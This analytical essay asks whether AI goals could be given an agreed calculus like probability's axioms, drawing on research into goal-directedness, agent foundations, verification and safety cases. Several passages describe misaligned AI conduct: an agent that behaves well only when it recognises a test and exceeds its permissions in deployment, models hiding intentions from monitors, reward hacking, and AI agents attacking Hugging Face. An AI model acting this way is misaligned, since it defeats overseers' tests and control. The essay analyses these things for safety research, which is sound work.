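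The result does not extend to agents that aim only at the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can choose optimally without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models still had a low average error. This error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was now the length of goal an agent could handle with a low average failure rate.

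The theorem does not help us find an unknown goal. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a world model and a policy. Richens and colleagues infer the world model from a policy and a goal. We cannot use their method to get the world model and then apply inverse reinforcement learning to find the goal, because their method already requires the goal. It also recovers the real probabilities of the environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. If the agent does well only by the standards of its own world model, the method recovers that model instead, but we still have to know the goals.

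### Looking inside a language model

If behaviour is not enough, researchers can try to examine the machine itself. Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. They gave it a text map of a square grid, with walls and a goal square, and asked it for one move at a time. They used 300 grids, from 7 to 15 squares wide and ranging from open spaces to mazes, with ten runs on each.

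The share of the model's moves that were optimal fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% without walls to 67% in mazes. When Arghal and colleagues rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, the model did about as well, so its success did not depend on a particular layout.

Arghal and colleagues then added keys to the grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. In grids with a key but no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short paths, the model picked it up in 67% of runs. With the key there, it reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate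 keys with progress in games. When there is a door, a model whose goal is the key itself makes the same moves as one that fetches the key only to open the door.

To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a probe, to identify the contents of each square from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text). The probe was right for about 70% of squares, and its estimates of the model's position and the goal's position were on average less than two steps off. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the grid the probe decoded. The researchers conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

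This is plausible, but the figure probably overstates the evidence for it. There are only four directions, so a move that is wrong on the real grid will sometimes be right on an inaccurate decoded map by chance. The decoded maps also matched the model's moves less well overall than the real grids did, which suggests some of the errors in the maps came from the probe.

Arghal and colleagues used another probe to try to read the model's plans. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time just before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% just afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy at reading the map fell from 75% to 60% over the same period. The researchers think that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the whole grid to the next move.

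None of this shows that the model uses the map to choose its moves. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activations, the moves changed only if they edited all of the network's layers at once, and they regard the causal link as an open question. Even if the model does use the map, that wouldn't show that its goal is to reach the goal square, because a model whose goal was to avoid the square would also need to encode its location.

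### Is there an objective measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern special cases, such as a grid with no cheese. Wandering at random is then as good a way to pursue cheese as any other, so the mouse scores 0 even if it wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues can accept this, since they regard the score as evidence and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

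The objection that goals have no natural level of detail is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within an hour. We can always add another condition to a goal, and a finite set of observations will fit many versions equally well. If all the cheese in our tests is cheddar, "wants cheese" and "wants cheddar" get the same score.

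Goals are even harder to measure when other agents are involved. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, and one of them moves away from it. It may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To tell which, we have to model what each mouse thinks about the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard do not think that looking inside the machine avoids these problems, because very different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. They acknowledge that a better classifier might have succeeded, so this is only weak evidence that goals leave no trace inside a network. They also argue that a goal may depend partly on the outside world. For example,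 a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be pursuing cheese without representing cheese.

Their most general argument starts from Dennett's own view. If attributing a goal is justified because it helps us predict behaviour, several different attributions can be equally justified in different contexts. A measure based on this idea then describes how well a system fits a model we have chosen, rather than a property the system has by itself.

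This seems right, but a relative measure can still be exact. The distances in Keynes's comparison are relative too, but how far one town is from another is not a matter of opinion. Once we fix the utility function, the actions and the environment, the mouse's score is 0.19, whoever calculates it. Rajcic and Søgaard do not reject such measures as tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where they fit. But an exact score for the goals on a list does not show whether the list is complete, and the goals that worry safety researchers most may be ones that nobody thought to include.

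Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations with many agents, without first defining any agent's goals. They concede that such simulations may become outdated as people find new uses for AI agents.

### Goals as utilities and goals as predictions

Most of these proposals express a goal as a utility function or as a set of outcomes to reach. Levine's survey compares utility maximisation with active inference, a formalism from neuroscience. In both, the agent has a world model with hidden states z and observations x. An agent that maximises utility updates its beliefs by Bayes's theorem. Because this exact update often takes too much computation, an active inference agent looks for the best approximation to it within a simpler family of beliefs.

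The two formalisms also represent goals differently. In active inference, a goal is a probability distribution g over observations, which gives a high probability to what the agent would like to observe. An animal whose g puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, in the sense that g makes it improbable, and acts to get warm. Levine describes a goal of this kind as "a prediction the agent works to make true". The agent chooses a policy π with a low expected free energy:

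F(π) = Σ E[−ln g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ)

The first sum is the agent's expected surprise, measured against g. In the second, I is the mutual information, or how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state from each observation. If g were just the agent's own forecast and there were no information term, the agent could avoid surprise by staying in a dark, quiet room.

A simple formula translates the first sum into a utility function:

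u = Σ ln g(xₜ)

Minimising expected surprise is then the same as maximising the expected value of u. The translation also works in reverse for any bounded utility on observations. If the mouse's utility is 1 for observing that it has the cheese and −1 for observing that it doesn't, g gives these observations probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 2, as the utilities do.

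The formula covers only utilities that depend on observations and add up over time. It does not cover goals about the hidden state itself, such as keeping a room warm. If the goal is instead a warm thermometer reading, an agent can do as well by holding the thermometer in warm water as by heating the room.

The information term has no counterpart in a utility function. An agent that maximises utility values information only if it can use it later, whereas an active inference agent values information for its own sake. Suppose that g gives red and blue a probability of 1/2 each. If a robot looks into a box that it knows contains a red ball, it learns nothing, so F is ln 2. F is also ln 2 for a box that it knows contains a blue ball. Now suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between the two boxes and hides the result. The expected surprise is still ln 2, but the robot expects to gain ln 2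 of information by looking, so F is 0. The robot is therefore indifferent between the two boxes but prefers the coin toss to either. The independence axiom rules this out, because a mixture of two equally good options cannot be better than both.

The information term also makes the unit of utility matter. Doubling the mouse's utilities to 2 and −2 changes g to about 0.98 and 0.02. An agent that maximises expected utility would behave as before, but in active inference the mouse becomes less willing to give up cheese to learn something.

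## Whether a calculus of goals could win similar agreement

Utility theory and active inference give goals different rules, since an agent that values information for its own sake can violate the independence axiom. The history of probability gives some reason to hope for agreement anyway:

1. Mathematicians agreed on a calculus of probability while people still disagreed about what probability is.
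2. Goals resemble probability in the respects that made this agreement possible.
3. Researchers could therefore agree on a calculus of goals while they still disagree about what goals are.

The first premise is true, although the agreement is firmest for finitely many events. The second is harder to judge. Slutsky's calculus was neutral between interpretations of probability but did not become standard, so neutrality alone was not enough. Kolmogorov's axioms were also based on old rules, were supported by frequencies, and could be developed with measure theory.

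### Rules that everyone already used

People had added and multiplied probabilities for about two hundred years before 1933, so Kolmogorov did not have to persuade anyone to accept these rules. Few rules about goals are as widely accepted. Hardly anyone objects to transitivity, but the rule that an agent ranks lotteries by their average utility also depends on independence and completeness, which some decision theorists reject. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the theorems people cite as proof that violating such axioms leads to losses do not prove it.

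Nobody disputes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem itself, but Allais thought his own preferences violated its independence axiom and saw nothing wrong with them. Kolmogorov's finite rules, by contrast, won acceptance because frequentists and Bayesians each thought their own notion of probability obeyed them.

Goals also have no agreed equivalent of the addition rule, which combines probabilities. If an AI system consists of several agents, we might want to work out the goal of the whole from the goals of the parts. Majority voting can fail to do this, as with the three board members whose majority votes go round in a circle. Other voting rules avoid the circle, but people disagree about which is best.

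### Something to check against

Frequencies obey the addition rule as a matter of arithmetic. The natural counterpart of frequencies for goals is choices, which we can also observe. But choices do not have to obey the independence axiom as a matter of arithmetic, and in Allais's example many people's choices violate it.

According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, coherence is consistent with any behaviour, which is the triviality objection again. Probability has a similar problem, so the objection is less damaging than it looks. Cournot's principle avoids the problem by applying only to events named in advance, and we can likewise name a goal before we observe the behaviour. If we predict that a mouse wants cheese, and it turns towards the cheese in all ten trials, we have good evidence that we were right. Whatever the mouse does, some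 utility function will fit it, but we can only write that function down after the mouse has moved.

A bridge principle for goals might therefore be that a capable agent will not keep missing easy opportunities to achieve a goal that somebody correctly ascribed to it in advance. This is harder to apply than Cournot's principle, which requires only a probability and a judgement about how small is small enough. We would also have to know what the agent can do and what it believes. A mouse that wants cheese but is always wrong about where the cheese is would fail every trial.

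### Mathematics to join

Theorists of goals can already draw on probability, game theory and logic, but these leave some basic questions open. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) listed several in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. "Agent foundations" is now the usual name for the search for a mathematical theory of agents.

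One of their examples is the goal of producing as much diamond as possible. We can define diamond by the arrangement of its atoms. But the machine's model of the world may be a computer program in which nothing is labeled "atom", and if the machine learns quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms in the old sense. It is then unclear what the goal refers to. Probabilities carry over easily when a new description refines the old one. If we recorded only whether a die roll was even and now record the number, "even" becomes {2, 4, 6} and keeps its probability. There is no agreed rule for carrying a goal from one description of the world to another.

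The probability calculus itself may need an extension for agents. Suppose an engineer knows exactly how a complicated machine of ramps and levers works, but has not worked out which of two chutes a ball will come out of. It seems reasonable for her to be unsure, but under the standard calculus anything that follows from a certainty is also certain, so she should already be certain of the answer. Every real agent is in her position when it considers the consequences of a plan. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein thought it was not yet clear which properties the probabilities should or could have in such cases.

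### Theory before machines

Soares and Fallenstein used probability as a precedent, but for a different conclusion from the numbered argument's. They thought people might safely ask a very capable machine to find better approximations to Bayesian reasoning, because probability theory describes the ideal to be approximated. Without that theory, we could only ask the machine for good ways to revise our confidence, and we would struggle to know whether it was answering the right question.

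They made the same point with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play it, because the moves do not follow from one another by necessity, as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 the American mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, listing every possible continuation as a branching tree and working backwards from the final positions. No computer can search the whole tree, but the idea makes clear what a practical chess program approximates.

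Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equally exact statement of the problem that an aligned AI system should solve. They doubted that testing alone could justify confidence in a system. In one experiment, a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It instead designed a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers.

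They acknowledged that inventors have often built things before anyone understood them, but thought this too dangerous for machines more intelligent than people. That danger is a good reason to want a theory of agents, but it does not show that there is one to find. Chess is a favourable example because its rules define winning.

### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether intelligence allows a theory of this kind. He contrasted momentum, which physicists can define with a precise equation, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is just as important in biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation that gives an organism's fitness in terms of its traits, because fitness depends on the whole organism and its environment. Ngo called the view that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum "realism about rationality", and he was sceptical of it.

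Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, replied that he also thought rationality was closer to fitness, but that biologists still needed the theory of evolution. Another participant mentioned the Price equation, which is exact even though fitness is hard to specify. If offspring have the same length as their parents, one form of it is

change in average length = Cov(fitness, length) / average fitness

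where Cov, the covariance, measures how much two quantities vary together. Suppose half the aphids on a plant are 2 mm long and have 10 offspring each, while the other half are 3 mm long and have 30. The covariance is 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the average fitness is 20, so the next generation is 0.25 mm longer on average. The equation holds whatever makes the longer aphids more successful.

In this respect, probability resembles fitness more than momentum. Nobody has a simple equation that gives the probability of any given event from more basic facts, and Kolmogorov's axioms leave nearly all probabilities unspecified. Ngo's contrast is therefore a weak reason to doubt that goals could have a calculus, but a better reason to doubt that we could use one to work out which goals a particular AI system has.

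A participant who was sceptical of MIRI's research raised a more practical objection, that an imprecise theory supports only conclusions close to the theory. For example, doctors can infer from the theory of evolution that overusing antibiotics will make them less effective. Engineers can build a search engine from logic gates, through many intermediate layers, only because each layer behaves almost exactly as the next requires. The sceptic doubted that a theory of rational agents would be precise enough to support conclusions about machine learning, and through them about advanced AI. One reply was that a computer still works when some of its transistors fail, so a theory with known margins of error could support several layers. This is right in principle, but the sceptic did not expect the margins to be narrow enough to be useful.

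Ngo later explained that he mainly doubted the ideal cases. He suspected that perfect rationality, like "perfect fitness", makes no sense, even though we can ask which of two animals is fitter. Demski answered that researchers had inherited this ideal from Bayesian decision theory and were trying to adapt it to agents with limited computing power. Kolmogorov's infinite probability spaces were also idealisations, but he could prove that adding ideal events leaves the probabilities of observable events unchanged. A theory of ideal agents would need a similar proof that its conclusions hold at least approximately for limited agents.

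### A theory without experiments

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, described the field as different from both ordinary mathematics and ordinary science, because Altair wants to understand something in the real world but works almost entirely by trying to prove theorems. Altair found it hard to imagine an experiment that would help. Chemists needed a great deal of data because everyday experience fits many theories of matter, but in Altair's view people already have enough experience of agents and lack only understanding.

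Altair's precedent is the theory of computation rather than probability. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing worked out what machines can compute, apparently without doing any experiments. Altair thought Turing's purpose was to build better computers. In the comments on *Agent foundations*, readers objected that Turing was trying to solve a problem Hilbert had posed in pure mathematics, and Altair admitted being unsure.

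The longest criticism there came from an anonymous commenter, who argued that the successes of pure theory are a misleading sample, because we hear about the elegant mathematics that later proved useful but not about the much larger amount that didn't. Computation may also be an unusually tidy concept, so comparing agents with it assumes what Altair needs to show. The commenter added that researchers can already test their theories on people and existing AI models, and that a theory that applies to neither is unlikely to apply to the first very powerful AI systems.

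Another commenter replied that Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Turing's machines all came from this kind of thinking, and that most experiments lead nowhere too. Altair answered that the aim is a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but that there was no theory to test yet after more than three years of work.

The history of probability supports the critic more than Altair. Kolmogorov did no experiments for his book, but gamblers, insurers and physicists had used the basic rules of probability for generations. Altair also argued that nobody can experiment on powerful agents because they do not exist. That argument was more convincing in August 2025 than it is now, after hundreds of AI agents set out to hack Hugging Face, although Altair had still more powerful systems in mind.

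Some tests were possible even in 2025. Cole Wyeth, another commenter, had used an ideal theory of prediction to guess that language models, without special training, would predict sequences generated by random computer programs reasonably well, and apparently they do. But this is evidence about how models predict, and a calculus of goals would need similar success in predicting what agents pursue.

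A commenter called Kaarel listed Pascal's work on probability with Turing's on computation and Darwin's on evolution, as parts of one large and growing study of thinking that will never end in a single theory of agents. On this view, probability is a precedent for many partial theories. Ngo endorsed the comment and said he had changed his mind "dramatically" since 2018. He now accepted something very close to realism about rationality, and thought we should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. He did not argue for this in the comment, so his change of mind is not much evidence either way.

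### One calculus, several or none

If goals are like probability, they will get one calculus with many interpretations. The best evidence for this would be people starting from different ideas of a goal and repeatedly arriving at the same rules. This happened with computation, when mathematicians proved that Turing's machines compute exactly the same functions as the lambda calculus, a system for rewriting formulas. It also happened with probability, when arguments from bets, from accuracy and from Cox's assumptions led to the same finite rules. It has happened only in part with goals. We can translate active inference's expected surprise into a utility function, but not its information term.

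Goals may instead need several calculi. Carnap thought "probability" covered two concepts, but both obeyed the same finite rules. Different concepts of a goal may not share rules in this way. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, an unfinished draft from 2026, quotes a discussion of what makes an agent coherent, in which Mateusz Bagiński distinguished how well a single fixed utility function explains an agent's behaviour from how far the agent avoids undermining itself. Someone who takes up the violin at 40 and astronomy at 50 does not undermine herself, but no simple utility function written down when she was 20 would predict both.

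The discussion also includes a proposal for a book that would establish which kinds of coherence are equivalent and which increase as agents become more capable. If only some kinds increased, and each kind helped predict different things, this would favour several calculi. Definitions of a goal can already conflict, since the maximizer and the minimizer, the two robots that always fetch the cheese, have the same goal under some definitions but not under others.

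There may also be no useful calculus of goals. People could still prove theorems, but they would have to study each AI system separately to predict anything about it. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* looks for a way to prove that the search for a calculus is hopeless, if it is. It is modeled on Immanuel Kant's argument that there are only three concepts of God, none of which has enough content to support a proof that God exists. A similar argument about agency would list every level of abstraction at which someone could define agency. For computation, these levels range from what any Turing machine can do to what a particular chip does. The argument would then show that no definition of agency has enough content to prove what researchers want.

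The draft leaves this argument unfinished and opens with a warning that it is currently incoherent. Giving up is not a refutation, as the draft acknowledges. Neither is slow progress, since 33 years passed between Hilbert's call for axioms and Kolmogorov's book. It would be stronger evidence if measures of goal-directedness that work for mice on a grid repeatedly failed to predict what language-model agents do in new situations.

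Present evidence favors several calculi of goals over a single one. Utility functions, ranked objectives and active inference are each useful for some purposes, and they translate only partly into one another. Researchers might still agree on a small set of rules, such as transitivity, but they could prove much less from these than mathematicians can from Kolmogorov's axioms.

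## Whether an agreed calculus would be enough for alignment guarantees

If researchers agreed on a full calculus of goals, its theorems would describe what an agent with certain goals will do, but an alignment guarantee concerns a particular AI system. To apply the theorems to that system, developers would also need three things that the axioms don't supply: a criterion for when a trained network counts as having a given goal, a method for finding out which goal it has, and a reason to think that the goal they specified is the right one.

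People who use probability have the same needs. Life insurers can meet them fairly easily:

| | Life insurance | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge principle | The company assumes that a very improbable number of deaths will not occur. | Researchers have no agreed rule for when a network has a goal. |
| Method | Actuaries estimate death rates from records. | Several goals fit the same behaviour. |
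| Right target | The contract defines the event on which the company pays. | A specification can omit something its writers intended. |

The insurer's first two entries correspond to Kolmogorov's Principles B and A. Levine thinks a theory that predicted an AI agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Until such a theory exists, investigators depend heavily on what agents write while they reason. Those who studied the attack on Hugging Face could read the agents' plans in transcripts, but newer models increasingly reason without producing any text.

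Two of Levine's examples show how a target can be wrong. In one, the designers of a content recommender want to benefit its users but measure success by the time people spend on the platform, so content that makes users angry or anxious can score well. In the other, a mathematician asks an AI tool to prove an inequality, and the tool returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. A better calculus would not help here, since the proof is already valid.

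### Why the interpretation can stay open

None of these needs requires settling what probability is. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 similar policyholders died last year. Ignoring costs and profit, an actuary who thinks probabilities are frequencies estimates the risk of death at 1% and charges €1,000 for a policy that pays €100,000. A Bayesian who began with a uniform prior charges €1,001.

Reliability engineers also calculate probabilities without settling what probability is. One of their tools is the fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into a failure of the whole. If two sensors in a self-driving car each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and they fail independently, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. The multiplication is the same whether 1/1,000 is a frequency, a propensity or a credence.

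Independence matters much more. Suppose the sensors fail only in fog, present 1% of the time, and each then misses one pedestrian in ten. Each still misses one in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000, 100 times as often as the engineers calculated. They have to study the sensors and the weather to discover this.

Theory can make engineering much safer without settling such questions. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper understanding of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

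A calculus of goals might be useful in the same way. Two engineers can agree that a drone will avoid highways, even if one thinks its goal is a state inside the machine and the other thinks the goal is a pattern in its behaviour. But they may disagree about what the drone will do after someone modifies it. The maximizer and the minimizer both fetched the cheese until an engineer replaced the function stored inside them. So the question of what a goal is can stay open only while every serious answer leads to the same predictions, and an alignment guarantee may have to cover modifications for which the predictions differ.

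### Ten thousand trials without a failure

Suppose an AI agent completes 10,000 test tasks without once exceeding its permissions. If each task has the same probability p of a failure, and the tasks are independent, the probability of this record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A frequentist finds the 95% upper bound on p by setting this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3.0 in 10,000

If the failure rate were any higher, the tests would have produced at least one failure with a probability of more than 95%.

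A Bayesian needs a prior. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, which has a density proportional to

1/√(p(1 − p))

It gives extra weight to values of p near 0 and 1. After the tests, 95% of her credence lies below 1.9 in 10,000. If she had spread her prior evenly, she would have got almost the same bound as the frequentist, 3.0 in 10,000, so the gap comes from her choice of prior rather than from what she thinks probability is. The gap is also small for most practical purposes. If the agent handles 100 million tasks a day, the frequentist's bound allows about 30,000 daily failures and hers allows about 19,000.

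Both calculations assume that conditions in deployment match those in the tests. This assumption does not follow from the axioms, and it is false if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the agent never fails a test that it recognises, but exceeds its permissions in one of every 100 tasks that it takes to be real. If it mistakes one test in 100 for a real task, each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a failure, and the agent has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000. Its failure rate in deployment would still be over 30 times the frequentist's upper bound. Only the 100 or so tests that it mistook for real tasks provide evidence about deployment, and 100 trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3 in 100. If the agent recognises every test, passing them all provides no evidence about its failure rate in deployment.

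Developers now treat this as a practical problem. OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Tests can also mislead when the agent conceals nothing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on a task for a long time. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff saw kinds of failure that earlier evaluations had not captured. They paused access and built new tests from these failures. Those tests make the same failures easier to find but do not show how many other kinds remain.

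### Failure rates too low to test

For some systems, a rate of 3 in 10,000 is far too high. Regulators expect an airliner's critical systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. In 1993, NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing cannot show that software fails this rarely. To get a 95% upper bound of one failure in a billion hours, engineers need about three billion hours of testing without a failure. This would take one copy of the software about 342,000 years, or 1,000 copies running at once about 342 years.

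Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to avoid so much testing. Reliability growth models predict future failures from how the failure rate falls as programmers fix errors, but these models also need too much testing when the target failure rate is so low. The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and choose the output by vote. If the versions fail independently, each can be much less reliable than the whole. But experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates, and Butler and Finelli thought the other arguments for it were too weak to justify adopting it as an axiom.

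AI developers can test faster than aircraft builders because they can run many copies of a model at once. A million copies would complete three billion hours in about four months. But simulated hours count as evidence only if dangerous situations arise as often in the simulation as in the world, and if the model responds to them the same way in both. More computing power makes testing faster, but it doesn't make either assumption more plausible.

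### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to rely on a mathematical argument instead of tests. In their programme, the world model for a delivery drone might cover the map, the wind and the motors, and the safety specification might forbid flying within 50 metres of a highway. The verifier would have to prove that a planned flight stays outside this zone, or is unlikely enough to enter it.

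This guarantee does not require anyone to know the drone's goal. If the verifier can check every output, the system itself can remain a black box. A guarantee therefore does not always require a calculus of goals. Such a calculus becomes relevant when the specification refers to the system's own states, as in a rule that a chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful. Verifying that rule requires a way to find out what the chatbot believes.

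Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (a complete account of everything humans might want in every context). Engineers already write specifications for limited properties, such as avoiding collisions. Harm is much harder to specify, because people disagree about borderline cases and because whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world.

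The options for a world model range from no model at all, through black-box simulators and models that experts have fully audited, to models proved to be sound abstractions of fundamental physics. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

The usual objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a guarantee can include the model's own unreliability. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof relative to the model covers n steps. The system should then meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

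(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, this is 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million steps. The proof does not provide the value of ε, so someone has to estimate it from tests or scientific knowledge. Evaluating the world model therefore raises the problem of very low failure rates again.

They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. The theorem that competent agents must have a world model gives this some support. But a machine may be able to use a model that nobody can audit, and a model that is accurate on average can still miss rare events. Their most convincing reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that they will be strong enough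 to support a useful bound.

People are especially hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the behaviours that a person might show, without giving them probabilities, and proving that the specification holds for all of them. It is hard to decide which behaviours to include. A guarantee for a self-driving car does not cover drivers who try to ram it if the list leaves them out, but if the list includes them, perhaps no car on the road can meet the specification.

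Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in 2024 that it is "probably infeasible to mathematically guarantee the real-world safety of an AI system". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists some less ambitious projects. In one, researchers extract part of what a network has learned and rewrite it as code that they can formally verify. This limits what the system can do, because not every ability can be written as code in this way. A physicist, for example, could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises her mother as she does.

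By 2026, progress was clearest on the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped in 2024 that machine learning would make proofs easier to find, and Levine reports that mathematicians who work with AI systems now often produce proofs that a computer can check. A faster verifier does not improve the world model or the specification, as the proof of the wrong inequality shows.

### Formal barriers to agreement

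People must also convey what they want to a machine. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves lower bounds on how much communication this takes. In his model, N agents, some human and some artificial, consider M objectives. Each objective is a function that gives every possible state a value from 0 to 1. The agents start with different credences about which state is actual and exchange messages. They agree when, for each objective, any two agents' expected values differ by at most a small number ε, with a probability of more than 1 − δ.

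Nayebi proves that in the worst case, every method of communication needs a number of bits at least proportional to

M N² log(1/ε)

This is true even if all the agents are perfect Bayesians with unlimited computing power, and no message is lost or dishonest. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the number of bits required, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

For ten objectives, 100 agents and an ε of 0.01, the formula gives about 660,000 bits, up to an unknown constant factor. That is less than a typical photograph takes up on a phone. The barrier is serious only if the number of objectives or agents is enormous, as it might be if someone tried to list all human values separately.

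With further assumptions, the number of states matters too. Nayebi considers agents who first settle on shared initial credences by a particular procedure, and whose messages can change the relevant likelihoods only gradually. In the worst case, these agents need a number of bits at least proportional to

M N² (Dν + log(1/ε))

where D is the number of states and ν measures how far apart their initial credences are. If a situation has 100 features that can each be present or absent, D is about 10³⁰.

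Agents with limited computing power must also learn about each other's credences by sampling. For one family of sampling methods, Nayebi proves that two agents whose credences differ by as little as ν may need a number of samples proportional to 1/ν. They could need billions of samples to notice a slight disagreement about a very rare state.

Nayebi concludes that "reward hacking is globally inevitable" when there are many states and few samples. (Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.) But the sampling theorem shows only that a certain family of methods can overlook rare states, not that an AI system will find and exploit one.

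The model also leaves out part of the alignment problem. All its agents use the same objective functions, so they can disagree only about facts. But two people who know all the facts may still disagree about whether honesty matters more than kindness, and the model can represent this only by treating the correct answer as another unknown fact. Agents that agree may also all be mistaken, and an AI system can agree that an outcome is valuable without pursuing it.

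Nayebi recommends choosing a small set of objectives that people can agree on, and focusing tests on the most dangerous situations instead of covering all situations evenly. This advice does not depend on the strongest claims. The theorems show how much one can prove about objectives without deciding what a goal is.

### Safety cases

AI companies mostly offer a different kind of assurance, called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a report that uses evidence and a structured argument to show that a system is safe enough in a given context. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already write them. A safety case can include a mathematical proof, but it can also rely on tests, monitoring and expert judgement. Anthropic thought a safety case should ideally conclude with a bound on the probability of a catastrophe. It published only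 sketches of such arguments, and expected a full case to run to hundreds of pages.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. OpenAI has begun with training. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning of their most capable models. The guidelines do not cover deployment, as The Indian Express notes. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

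The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he did not know whether the proposal would be enough, but that fully implementing it would greatly improve on current practice.

By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. It also admitted that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it uses several layers of protection. If one fails, others may still prevent or limit the harm. At each stage the company evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient, and an internal advisory group may review the decision. The claim that they are sufficient is about the whole arrangement around a model, and it would make sense even if nobody knew the model's goals.

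Like the two sensors in fog, both layers could fail together, because a model that hides its intentions from a monitor may also behave well in tests of its alignment. To calculate the combined risk, the company would need to know how often this happens.

Even a guarantee that a system is aligned might not make it safe. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, think a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They propose shared limits on capabilities and would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each limit.

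### Comparable claims and detectable errors

An agreed calculus could still make claims about goals more useful. Suppose two companies describe their coding agents with utilities on the same scale, where finishing a task within the agent's permissions has a utility of 1 and finishing it by exceeding them has a utility of 0. The first company reports a utility of 0.6 for stopping to ask a person, and the second reports 0.4. If going ahead is certain to finish the task, the first agent should go ahead only when it thinks it has more than a 60% chance of staying within its permissions. The second should go ahead whenever it thinks the chance is above 40%, so it accepts a greater risk of exceeding them. Nobody could work this out if both companies had written only that their agents "usually ask first".

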